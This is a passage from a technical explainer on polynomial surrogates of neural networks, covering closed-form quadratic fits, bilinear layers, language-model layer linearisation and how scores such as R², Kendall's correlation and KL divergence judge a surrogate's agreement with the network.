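With a single Gaussian there is a shortcut, because recoding the inputs to be uncorrelated also makes their squares and products uncorrelated. Applying Stein's lemma twice then gives

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}[f] + \beta\cdot(x-\mu) + \tfrac12\Big[(x-\mu)^{\!\top} H\,(x-\mu) - \mathrm{tr}(HC)\Big], \qquad H = \sum_k a_k\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma''(u_k)]\,w_k w_k^{\!\top}$$

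$H$ is the network's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the inputs, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A ReLU has curvature only at its corner, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1, so its average second derivative is the density of its potential at zero. A unit therefore adds more curvature to the surrogate when more inputs fall close to its corner.

The building network, $f = |x_1 - x_2|$, is a convenient test. If the two inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/3, each unit's potential has a standard deviation of 0.816 and a density of 0.489 at zero. Together, the two units give a coefficient of 0.49 on each square and −0.98 on the product, the same values as the regression on Gaussian queries.

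The formula also gives definite coefficients when the inputs are perfectly correlated. If the thermostat setting always mirrors the weather, a regression on queries cannot determine a unique quadratic. The formula returns one that depends only on $x_1 - x_2$, as the network does, because its directions come from the network's weights.

### One ReLU and one tanh

For a single ReLU with a standard normal input $z$, the best linear fit is $0.399 + 0.5z$, with an R² of 0.733. The best quadratic is $0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z^2$, with an R² of 0.967. The quadratic is close to the ReLU for typical inputs but rises again as $z$ becomes more negative. At $z = -4$ it gives 1.39 instead of 0.

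These values depend on where the inputs are centred. The next table keeps the standard deviation at 1 and moves the mean:

| Mean of the input | Slope of the linear fit | Coefficient of the square | R², linear | R², quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

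The unit is the same in every row, but its fitted slope goes from almost 0 to almost 1. The fit is much worse for a unit that is usually off than for one that is usually on. The output of a unit that is usually off varies little, so one such unit hardly affects the fit of a whole network. But if most of the hidden units respond only to rare inputs, even the best quadratic may fit the network poorly.

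For tanh with standard normal inputs, a least-squares line fits much better than the first-order Taylor expansion at zero. The Taylor expansion is the line $z$, which has an R² of about 0.54 because tanh levels off. The least-squares line has a slope of about 0.61, the average derivative of tanh over these inputs, and an R² of about 0.93. Adding a squared term doesn't improve either fit, since tanh is antisymmetric.

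Adding a cubic term widens the difference. The third-order Taylor polynomial, $z - z^3/3$, has an R² of about −1.08 over the same inputs, so a constant would fit better. The least-squares cubic is about $0.79z - 0.06z^3$ and has an R² of 0.99. These inputs are much more spread out than NN2Poly's weight restriction would allow. If their standard deviation were 0.1, the least-squares slope would be 0.99, and the choice of method would hardly matter.

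### Gaussian mixtures and gated units

Images of ten different digits don't follow a single Gaussian distribution. Belrose and Rigg therefore extend the method to mixtures, in which each input comes from one of several Gaussian components, such as one per class. The covariance between inputs and output is then the average covariance within the components, which Stein's lemma still gives, plus the covariance between the component means of the inputs and those of the output.

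Because of the second part, the slope for a mixture generally differs from the average gradient. Suppose half of a ReLU's inputs lie tightly around −1 and half around 3. The gradient is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, so the average gradient is 0.5. But the best line passes through (−1, 0) and (3, 3), so its slope is 0.75.

The method also works for gated linear units, which replace the ordinary hidden layer in many recent language models. A gated unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs, $u$ and $v$, and outputs $\sigma(u)\,v$. For Gaussian inputs, its average is

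$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\,v] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)]\,\mathbb{E}[v] + \mathrm{Cov}(u, v)\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)]$$

and the other averages follow in the same way.

Interactions are a much larger part of what a gated unit $\sigma(u)v$ computes. If $\sigma$ is a ReLU and $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normals, the best linear fit is $0.399v$, with an R² of 0.32. Adding the product term gives $0.399v + 0.5uv$ and raises the R² to 0.82. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) points out that layers of ReLU-gated units are made of quadratic pieces, while ordinary ReLU layers are made of linear ones. A quadratic surrogate can match any one of those quadratic pieces exactly, but it can't reproduce the change from one piece to another.

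### The test on handwritten digits

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer and saved copies of it throughout training. For each copy they fitted a linear and a quadratic surrogate, using a Gaussian mixture that matched the mean and covariance of the real images of each digit.

An exact fit was feasible for the linear surrogate but not for the quadratic one. With 784 pixels, the quadratic regression has 308,504 columns apart from the intercept. Their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries and takes up about 380 gigabytes, far more than a single H100 graphics card can hold. The time to solve the regression grows with the sixth power of the number of pixels, so doubling the width and height of the images would multiply it by 4,096.

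When the inputs are independent standard normals, all the columns are uncorrelated, with a variance of 2 for the squares and 1 for the rest, so each coefficient depends only on its own column. Belrose and Rigg started from this solution and finetuned the coefficients by gradient descent on random samples from the mixture, so their quadratic results on MNIST come partly from sampling. Least squares has no false minima where the descent could get stuck, so the result should be close to the exact answer, although the sampling left visible noise in the quadratic's scores.

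The quadratic surrogates explained well over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, even at the end of training. Much of this fit may come from the shape of ReLU. If the potentials were independent and centred on zero, the quadratic would explain 96.7% of the variance whatever the network had learned.

The changes during training are more informative. Belrose and Rigg tracked the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus the R² between the surrogate and the network. For the linear surrogate, this fraction began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while for the quadratic it stayed nearly constant. They conclude that the network had relied mostly on single pixels and was learning to use pairs of pixels in this phase. They had also predicted that the quadratic surrogate would get worse later, as the network learned still more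 complex patterns, but the results show little sign of this.

Whether the network appears to become simpler early in training depends on the choice of score. In the first few hundred steps, the fraction of variance unexplained fell for both surrogates, but the KL divergence, which Belrose and Rigg used to compare predicted class probabilities, did not fall.

The evidence is limited to a network with one hidden layer on an easy dataset, and the surrogates were both fitted and scored on synthetic images. Belrose and Rigg cite earlier work in which people found samples from such a mixture hard to tell from real digits, so the synthetic images are probably a fair substitute on MNIST. Synthetic samples are less likely to be a fair substitute for photographs or text. The derivation also fails for a second hidden layer, because that layer's inputs have passed through an activation function and are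 no longer Gaussian.

### Reading the quadratic part through its eigenvectors

To make the squares and products of the MNIST surrogates readable, Belrose and Rigg reorganise them with an eigendecomposition. They put the coefficients into a symmetric matrix $Q$, with the squares on the diagonal and half of each product's coefficient in the two matching off-diagonal places. Then

$$x^{\!\top} Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

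The eigenvectors $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in input space, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are their weights. The decomposition replaces the pairwise products with a sum of squares. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, their eigenvectors describe most of the quadratic part.

For the building network, the eigenvectors are $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ with an eigenvalue of 0.98 and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ with an eigenvalue of 0. The three quadratic coefficients reduce to a single direction, the difference between the two temperatures. A pure product has two directions with opposite signs:

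$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

When only one input is present, the two squares cancel. They add up to something only when both inputs are present.

In MNIST, each eigenvector has one number per pixel, so an analyst can display it as an image. Belrose and Rigg followed the top eigenvector for the digit 3 through an extra-long training run. It started to look like a 3 later than the linear coefficients did, and both were easiest to recognise between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps. The network then began to overfit, and the eigenvector developed visual artefacts.

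The size of an eigenvalue is only a partial guide to importance. It depends on how the analyst scaled the inputs, and a direction with a large eigenvalue contributes little if the inputs hardly vary along it, as can happen with image pixels near the edge that are almost always blank. The squares give an image and its negative the same value, so an eigenvector's overall sign has no meaning.

### Bilinear layers, where the quadratic is exact

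If a gated unit has no activation function, its output is $u\,v$, the product of two weighted sums. A layer of such units is called bilinear, and without biases its output is exactly quadratic in its inputs, with no linear terms. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained networks with these layers and applied the eigendecomposition directly to the weights (*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, 2024). Their analysis needs no reference distribution and has no approximation error unless the analyst drops some of the eigenvectors.

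The change reduced performance only slightly in their tests. In language modelling, bilinear layers reached the same loss as standard gated layers when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data.

On MNIST, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, each in a different position, and the next two responded to the lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were similar in networks trained separately, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Networks trained without regularisation put weight on outlying pixels, and adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more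 like digits.

Pearce and colleagues ran a more demanding test on a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. A classifier had to label an image "true" if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. They trained a bilinear network on this task, and its decomposition had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target picture. The rule suits the method unusually well, because squaring gives the same result for a picture and its negative. They could not apply the method to the challenge's original network because it was not bilinear.

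Pearce and colleagues also showed that the eigenvectors affect the network's decisions. Without running the network, they used them to construct patterns that, when added to the test images, lowered accuracy more than randomly rearranged versions of the same patterns did. (Belrose and Rigg tested their ReLU network by removing input directions instead.)

The language-model results are harder to judge. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear model on simple stories and used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into more interpretable features, to label the inputs and outputs of its layers. In an example they say they cherry-picked, one output feature was active on negation words such as "not" and "never". When the model would otherwise have favoured a negative next word such as "bad", the feature made positive words such as "good" more likely. It worked much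 like the product above, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative eigenvalue (−0.66). A sentiment feature alone activated both eigenvectors, and their contributions cancelled, but together with a negation it activated the one with the positive eigenvalue. The combined output of the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation overall, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

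Across three models, approximations using only two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with most features on inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to 56% of the variance, so the remaining eigenvectors still matter. The method also needs a meaningful output direction. A classifier provides one for each class, but in the middle of a deep network Pearce and colleagues had to find them with autoencoders trained on data. The eigenvectors also may not correspond to single concepts, because the decomposition forces them to be perpendicular even if the concepts are not.

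### Polynomials for the layers of language models

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, contains a small feed-forward network in every layer. This network usually has one hidden layer, as the closed form requires, and Belrose and Rigg suggest approximating it with their quadratic. It is not yet known whether a quadratic would fit well enough. If it doesn't, using a higher degree would be impractical, because a layer with tens of thousands of activations would have far too many cubic terms.

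In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) reports discouraging results for GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Balogh ran text through the model, fitted a linear surrogate to each feed-forward layer, and then fitted polynomials of degree two to seven to the residuals. On the 10% of tokens with the largest residuals, the R² never exceeded 0.06 in layer 9 or 0.26 in layer 11. Sorting the tokens into groups and fitting each group separately did not help.

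These scores apply only to the remainder on the most difficult tokens. A quadratic could still have a high R² on the whole layer if the linear part explains most of the layer's output. Too little data may have affected some of the polynomial fits, but it is unlikely to explain the poor quadratic ones. Balogh used 100,000 tokens and reduced the inputs to 50 directions, for which a full polynomial has 1,326 terms at degree two and 316,251 at degree four. The results were similar with only 10 directions, for which a quadratic has 66 terms.

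Balogh's explanation is that the layers work like switches. One neuron in layer 11 was active on 11% of all tokens but on 81% of the most nonlinear ones. This is consistent with the table for a single ReLU, where rarely active units had the worst quadratic fits even with Gaussian inputs. The best result came from paragraph breaks, where a cubic reached an R² of 0.45.

Linear surrogates can nevertheless replace many layers at little cost. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) fitted them by least squares to 10,000 tokens of text and swapped them into six models, one layer at a time. The score was the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. These are the results for four of the models:

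| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

Perplexity can rise only slightly even when the surrogate approximates the layer poorly. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the final prediction may hardly change if one layer's contribution is wrong. In GPT-2 Small, deleting layer 11's feed-forward network raised perplexity by only 10.1% on the tokens where Balogh found it to be almost linear. The figures for Pythia-2.8B may be somewhat too high, since its linear surrogates had 2,561 coefficients per output and fewer than four tokens per coefficient. Too few tokens can't fully explain the Pythia results, though, because Pythia-160M had 13 tokens per coefficient and still did badly.

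Polynomial replacements have some theoretical support. *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses an idealised transformer whose dimensions grow very large, and shows that a polynomial of finite degree can replace the activation function without changing the model's error. This result concerns accuracy and doesn't establish fidelity, because two models can have the same error and still give different outputs.

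An exact quadratic requires a bilinear layer, but *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that language models in use still have gated layers with a nonlinear activation function. A developer who wants a bilinear layer has to train the model from scratch. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) avoids this by training a separate quadratic autoencoder on an existing language model's activations. The analyst can read the autoencoder's features exactly from its weights, but these features describe how the activations are arranged, not how the model's layers compute them.

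## Scoring agreement with the network

Analysts need to check how closely a polynomial matches the network's outputs, whether they obtained it from queries or from the weights. The most common score is R² to the network, but researchers also use root-mean-square error, correlations, label agreement and KL divergence. The same surrogate can look perfect on one of these measures and useless on another.

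### Numerical outputs

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average of $(f-g)^2$ and has the same units as the output. Dividing that average by the variance of $f$ gives the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus R². Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so some analysts also report the mean absolute error.

Pearson's correlation measures how close a plot of $g$ against $f$ comes to a rising straight line, regardless of the line's steepness or height. Kendall's correlation uses only the order of the outputs. It is the probability that $f$ and $g$ rank two randomly drawn inputs the same way, minus the probability that they rank them in opposite ways.

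Suppose $f$ is a logit whose sign decides between two classes, and that it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Here are four surrogates of it:

| Surrogate | R² | RMSE | Pearson | Kendall | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1f$ | 0.19 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| $f + 1$ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66% |
| $f^3$ | −9.00 | 3.16 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 100% |
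| $f$ plus random errors of standard deviation 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 91% |

The first surrogate is $0.1f$, so its error is $0.9f$ and its R² is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, although both correlations are perfect. The last surrogate has by far the best R² but the lowest Kendall correlation, because small errors can reorder inputs whose outputs are close together.

An identity connects R² with Pearson's correlation, $r$. If $m_f$ and $m_g$ are the means of the two functions and $s_f$ and $s_g$ their standard deviations, then

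$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(\frac{s_g}{s_f} - r\right)^2 - \left(\frac{m_f - m_g}{s_f}\right)^2$$

The first subtraction lowers $R^2$ when the surrogate's outputs have the wrong spread, and the second lowers it when their average is wrong. A least-squares surrogate has neither fault on the distribution used to fit it, so $R^2$ equals $r^2$ there. $R^2$ and $r^2$ can differ a lot when the analyst computes the polynomial from a Taylor series, shrinks its coefficients with a penalty, or scores it on other inputs.

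*When stakes are high* (2020) reports both kinds of score for surrogates of boosted-tree models. For its own surrogate, the average of Pearson's correlation and a rank correlation was at least 0.95 on four of six datasets. With a Pearson correlation of 0.95, R² is at most 0.90 and can be much lower.

R² also depends on how much the network's output varies. For example, the quadratic fitted to the building network, $f = |x_1 - x_2|$, on inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1 has an R² of 0.92 and an RMSE of 0.13 over that range. In a small square that extends 0.1 to each side of (0.5, −0.5), its RMSE is slightly lower, at 0.11, but its R² is −0.94. R² is negative there because the network's output varies so little within the square that a constant would fit it better than the quadratic does. Reporting R² and RMSE together shows both the size of the error and how it compares with the variation in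 the output.

The same issue affects scores for local surrogates. In *Newton-Puiseux Analysis for Interpretability and Calibration of Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, Migus (2025) fitted polynomials, typically of degree four, around inputs where a classifier's confidence was low. He scored each polynomial on 500 new perturbations by RMSE, mean absolute error, Pearson correlation and sign agreement. On a synthetic dataset the RMSE was below 0.09. Whether that error is small depends on how much the difference between the two logits varies near the chosen input.

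### Classifiers

Label agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network choose the same class. It suits a user who acts only on the chosen class, but it ignores confidence. The surrogate $0.1f$ agrees with the network on every label, but when the network's logit is 4, the network gives a probability of 0.98 and the surrogate gives only 0.60. Label agreement can also be high simply because one class is rare. If a network flags 2% of transactions as fraud, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 98% of the time.

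Similar accuracy is weak evidence of agreement. If the network and the surrogate are each right on 90% of cases but make their mistakes on different cases, they agree on only 80%. Classifiers with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ agree on at least $a_1 + a_2 - 1$ of the cases. The heart-disease network and extracted tree that Craven and Shavlik compared had accuracies of 84.5% and 81.8%, which guarantee agreement on only 66.3% of cases.

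By the same reasoning, label agreement gives only a range for the surrogate's accuracy. If a surrogate agrees with a 90%-accurate network on 95% of cases, its accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

#### KL divergence

KL divergence compares full sets of class probabilities. If the network gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the surrogate gives it $q_k$, the divergence on one input is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

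and the score is the average over inputs. It is zero only if the probabilities match, and it has no upper limit. It becomes very large when the surrogate almost rules out a class that the network considers likely.

A lower divergence doesn't always mean better agreement on labels. If the network gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99 and the surrogate gives it 0.90, the divergence is 0.071 and they choose the same class. If the network gives it 0.55 and the surrogate gives it 0.45, the divergence is 0.020, but they choose different classes. KL divergence also hides large errors in the logits where the network is confident, so R² on the logits is a better main score for studying how the network combines its inputs.

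#### Two accurate classifiers with nothing else in common

Two models' probabilities can be highly correlated merely because both models are accurate. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two independent classifiers that are nearly always right on two equally common classes, with outputs close to 0 for one class and close to 1 for the other. Plotted against each other, their outputs form dense clusters near (0, 0) and (1, 1). These clusters pull Pearson's correlation towards 1, even though the small differences within each cluster are unrelated.

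Pearson's correlation and R² can be high even when two classifiers' rankings within each class agree no more often than chance. If both classifiers are 99% accurate, Pearson's correlation is about 0.96 and R² is about 0.92. Kendall's correlation is only about 0.5, because half of all pairs contain one case from each class, and the classifiers nearly always rank just those pairs the same way.

The two classifiers give similar outputs, so one could replace the other in most uses. But the score of 0.92 would mislead an analyst who wants to know why the network is more confident about one member of a class than about another, because the surrogate is no help in explaining those differences. Scoring the surrogate separately within each class would reveal this failure.

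Engel and colleagues then scored surrogates that classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. They built six for ResNet18, an image classifier, each with a different measure of similarity. Two of these had the same accuracy, 0.30 percentage points below the network's, but their Kendall correlations with the network were 0.78 and 0.41, a difference in faithfulness that could not be seen from accuracy alone.

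They also measured how often the surrogate and the network made the same mistake, by dividing the number of cases where both chose the same wrong class by the number that either got wrong. For BERT-base, a language model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, this reversed the ranking of some surrogates. The surrogate that best matched the network's order of confidence, with a Kendall correlation of 0.81, shared 67% of mistakes, while another with a correlation of 0.52 shared 91%.

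Kendall's correlation needs a baseline too. Engel and colleagues regard their main surrogates' scores, all at least 0.70, as high. They calculated these from the probability of the correct class, which an accurate network puts near 1 for most inputs, so the 0.5 from the two-cluster example isn't the right baseline. A better one would be the correlation between two networks trained separately on the same data. A surrogate's 0.7 would be much less impressive if that correlation were 0.6 than if it were 0.2.

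Engel and colleagues trained most of their surrogates on the true labels. Surprisingly, when they trained surrogates on the network's outputs instead, the Kendall correlation fell in nine of the eleven comparisons they report and rose clearly in only one. They suggest that training on the labels gives the surrogate the same optimisation problem as the network. Whatever the cause, fitting a surrogate to the network doesn't guarantee a better result on every measure. Least squares guarantees only the best R² that a polynomial of the chosen form can reach on the inputs used to fit it.

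### What to compare a score with

The simplest baseline is a surrogate that gives the same output for every input. For a numerical output, this constant is the average of $f$, and its RMSE is the standard deviation of $f$. For label agreement, it is the class the network predicts most often, and for KL divergence, the network's average class probabilities. A surrogate that barely beats this baseline captures little of how the network's output depends on its input.

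The next surrogate to compare is linear, followed by one that adds squares and then one that also adds products. For the building network, comparing their scores shows that the interaction provides nearly all of the quadratic's fit, which can't be seen from the quadratic's score of 0.91 alone.

When R² is already high, the fraction of variance unexplained shows gains more clearly. On the shortest film reviews in the SPEX experiments, adding pairs to an additive model raised R² from 0.84 to 0.96. The unexplained fraction fell from 0.16 to 0.04, so the pairs accounted for three quarters of the variance the additive model had missed.

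If the inputs are correlated, the gain in R² from each type of term depends on the order in which the analyst adds them. If the building's thermostat setting always mirrors the weather, adding squares to a linear surrogate raises its R² from 0 to 1, and products then add nothing. Adding the products first produces the same gain, and the squares then add nothing. The analyst should therefore try both orders before attributing the gain to interactions.

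An untrained network with the same architecture is another useful comparison. The shape of ReLU alone can give a quadratic a high R², so if the trained network scores no higher than the untrained one, the score gives little information about what the network learned.

#### Fresh queries

The number of fresh queries limits the precision of every score. With 500 queries, a label agreement of 95% has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the errors are roughly normal, the fraction of variance unexplained, 1 − R², has a standard error of about a tenth of its value, or about 0.01 for a fraction of 0.09. Much larger samples are needed when a few rare inputs cause most of the error.

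#### A second reference distribution

Fresh queries from the same source can't reveal behaviour that the source never triggers. For example, Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of an image classifier's training images and changed those images' labels to one chosen class, so the network learned to give that label to any image with the square. They then tested their surrogates on clean images and on images with the square.

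One surrogate used similarities in the network's last hidden layer. Its accuracy was 3.5 percentage points below the network's on clean images and 81 points below on images with the square, where the planted label counted as correct. Its Kendall correlation with the network fell only from 0.55 to 0.45, so the failure was hard to detect from the correlation.

An analyst rarely knows of such a trigger in advance, but can still score the surrogate on a second plausible source of data, such as records from another year, or real records if the surrogate was fitted on shuffled ones. If the scores differ, the analyst should report both.

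### Eshbaugh's linearity score

Eshbaugh (June 2025, revised February 2026) calls the R² of the best linear surrogate the linearity score, $\lambda(f)$. The score depends only on the network function and the reference distribution, so a network can score near 1 on data with a strongly curved pattern if it failed to learn the curve.

His experiments ask whether a surrogate with a high score also predicts the data well. In the test on Californian house prices, the network had 128 hidden units, and he scored it and its linear surrogate in the training range (the middle 80% of incomes) and in the two tails:

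| Income range | Fidelity, $\lambda(f)$ | Network's RMSE to the data | Surrogate's RMSE to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity is nearly the same in the middle and at the top, but the surrogate is much less accurate than the network in the middle and more accurate at the top. Eshbaugh explains that the surrogate continues to approximate the network at the top, where the network no longer fits the data. This convincingly shows that fidelity can stay nearly constant while relative accuracy changes. The reversal is less certain because the surrogate's advantage at the top is 0.086, and the network's RMSE there has an uncertainty of ±0.069.

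Fidelity may be only 0.29 in low-income districts because the network's predictions vary less there, which would lower R² as it did in the small square around (0.5, −0.5). Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity to highly nonlinear behaviour, but that explanation doesn't fit, because the surrogate loses less accuracy in these districts than in the middle range, where fidelity is 0.65.

A rough calculation supports this. If the network's errors are unrelated to the gap between surrogate and network, the average squared gap is the surrogate's squared RMSE minus the network's. The RMSE between surrogate and network is then about 0.40 at the low end and 0.50 in the middle, so the surrogate would be closer to the network where its fidelity is lower. The assumption fails at the top, where the difference is negative, so the calculation is only suggestive. Reporting the RMSE between surrogate and network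 in each range would settle the question.

#### Testing the insurance result

Eshbaugh's medical insurance network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, had an R² of 0.87 against the true costs. A linear model fitted directly to those costs scored 0.78. The linear surrogate scored only 0.67, although its fidelity to the network was 0.92.

A linear pattern in the network's errors could make the surrogate less accurate than the other linear model, and a short calculation shows how strong that pattern would have to be. Call the true costs $y$ and the linear model fitted to them $b$. If $b$ is the least-squares fit, its errors are uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, including $b - g$. The surrogate's error therefore splits into two parts:

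$$\mathbb{E}[(y-g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(y-b)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(b-g)^2]$$

These are 0.33 = 0.22 + 0.11 as shares of the variance of $y$. If $g$ is also the least-squares fit to $f$ on the same distribution, then $b - g$ is the best linear prediction of $y - f$, the network's error. That error totals 0.13, so a linear function of the inputs, including any constant offset, would account for about 85% of it (0.11 out of 0.13).

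Such an error is possible, as the building example shows. The same identity holds for quadratics, and the directly fitted quadratic had an R² of 0.84 against the meter readings, while the surrogate had 0.65. The gap of 0.19 is about two thirds of the network's total error of 0.29. But that network was designed to ignore the difference between heating and cooling costs. A network trained on real data would normally learn the linear pattern first, because it is the easiest to find.

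The insurance figures also have two implausible consequences if both fits are optimal. An ordinary linear regression on the network's errors would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for something as unpredictable as medical costs. The second consequence concerns the nonlinear parts of $y$ and $f$. The nonlinear part of $y$ has a variance of 0.22, and the nonlinear part of the network's error is only 0.02. The nonlinear part of $f$ must therefore have a variance of at least

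$$\left(\sqrt{0.22} - \sqrt{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 0.11$$

A fidelity of 0.92 means that the mean squared difference between the surrogate and the network is 8% of the variance of $f$. The variance of the network's predictions would then be about a third larger than that of the actual costs. Predictions usually vary less than the targets, because a network can't predict the random part of a new case. Rounding in the published figures could account for almost all of the excess, but it would still be unusual for the predictions to vary about as much as the costs.

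It is more likely that one of the assumptions is wrong. There are several possible causes:

- **Different splits.** If the scores come from different sets of patients, subtracting one from another has no clear meaning. The surrogate may also have been fitted on a different set from the direct linear model.
- **A small sample.** The identity is exact only on the cases used for fitting. On a small test set, a few very expensive patients can change every R² by several hundredths. This probably can't explain the whole gap if both linear models were scored on the same patients, since their scores would tend to rise and fall together.
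- **An imperfect fit.** If training of the surrogate stopped before it reached the least-squares solution, $g$ could be far from $b$ even though the network's errors had little linear pattern. This could in principle account for most of the gap and still leave a fidelity of 0.92. The true linearity score would then be higher than 0.92.

Anyone with the network and the data could check the published figures by regressing $y - f$ on the inputs, using the same cases for all the models. An R² near 0.85 would confirm them, and one near zero would suggest a problem with the splits or the fit. Until then, the result is good evidence that a surrogate can have high fidelity and poor accuracy, but weak evidence that this is common.

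### What a fidelity score supports

An R² to the network does support a definite claim about individual outputs. On inputs from the reference distribution, the share on which the surrogate is wrong by more than $t$ standard deviations of $f$ is at most

$$\frac{1 - R^2}{t^2}$$

With an R² of 0.91, the surrogate differs from the network by more than one standard deviation of the network's output on at most 9% of inputs, and by more than two on at most 2.25%. These bounds hold for any shape of error, but only on the input distribution used to compute R². They don't establish that the surrogate is accurate on the data or that it depends on the same inputs as the network.

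R² doesn't identify the inputs on which the errors occur. Suppose a network has a rule that raises its output by three standard deviations on one input in 1,000. The rule accounts for less than 1% of the variance, so a surrogate can miss it and still have an R² of 0.99. If the rule concerns a dangerous drug combination, 0.99 is too low. An R² of 0.7 might be enough for ranking a few dominant input variables if the ranking stays the same on a second reference distribution.

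No single R² threshold suits every surrogate, because the same R² can correspond to a small or a large error in the output's units and is easier to reach on some distributions than on others. It is more useful to decide how large an error the user can tolerate, then report the share of fresh queries on which the surrogate stays within it. The quadratic for the building is within 0.25 units of the network on eight of the nine combinations, which may be good enough for planning an energy budget. But it predicts some energy use on all three combinations where the network predicts none, so it would be useless for finding out when the heating and cooling are off.

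## Reading the coefficients and finding what is missing

Once a quadratic fits the network well enough, the analyst can read its coefficients, but these depend partly on where the analyst put zero for each input and which units the inputs are in. So two analysts can write the same function with different coefficients, and one version can contain a main effect (an effect that an input has by itself) that the other lacks.

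### Zero points and units

Take $f = x_1x_2$, where both inputs have a mean of 5. Written this way, the function is a pure interaction. Now subtract the means, so that $c_1 = x_1 - 5$ and $c_2 = x_2 - 5$:

$$x_1x_2 = (c_1+5)(c_2+5) = c_1c_2 + 5c_1 + 5c_2 + 25$$

Each input now has a main effect of 5. Both versions are correct, because a linear coefficient in a full quadratic is the slope at the point where all inputs are zero. Changing $x_1$ does nothing at the original zero, because $x_2$ is also zero there, but raising $x_1$ by one at the means adds 5 to the output. If the inputs only range from 3 to 7, no case is near the original zero, so the centred version is more useful.

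Moving the zero points changes the intercept and the linear coefficients but not the coefficients of the squares and products. It can make main effects disappear. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, which has two main effects and an interaction but can be rewritten as $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$, which has only an interaction.

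On/off inputs have the same problem. In 0/1 coding, AND is $x_1x_2$ and OR is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which look like different kinds of function. In −1/1 coding they are

$$\text{AND} = \tfrac14(1 + z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_2), \qquad \text{OR} = \tfrac14(3 + z_1 + z_2 - z_1z_2)$$

The main effects are identical, and the interactions have the same size but opposite signs. Lengerich and colleagues use this to reinterpret a simulation study that seemed to show random forests are bad at learning interactions between genetic variants. The study's data-generating equations included an "interaction only" and a "synergistic" one. After recoding, the interaction was equally strong in both, but the main effects were three times as strong in the synergistic one. The results then suggest that forests find an interaction more easily when its inputs also have strong main effects.

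Coefficients also depend on the inputs' units. If $x_1$ changes from metres to centimetres, its linear coefficient and the coefficient of every product containing it shrink by a factor of 100, and the coefficient of its square shrinks by a factor of 10,000. Before comparing coefficients, the analyst should multiply each linear coefficient by its input's standard deviation, each product's coefficient by both inputs' standard deviations, and each square's coefficient by its input's variance. Even then, squares and products aren't quite comparable because their variances differ. For independent, centred inputs with a standard deviation of 1, a product has a variance of 1, while a square has a variance of 2 if the input is normal and 0.8 if it is uniform.

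### Variance shares for independent inputs

Comparing shares of variance avoids these difficulties. The functional ANOVA decomposition (from "analysis of variance"), also called high-dimensional model representation, writes any function as a sum of parts:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \cdots$$

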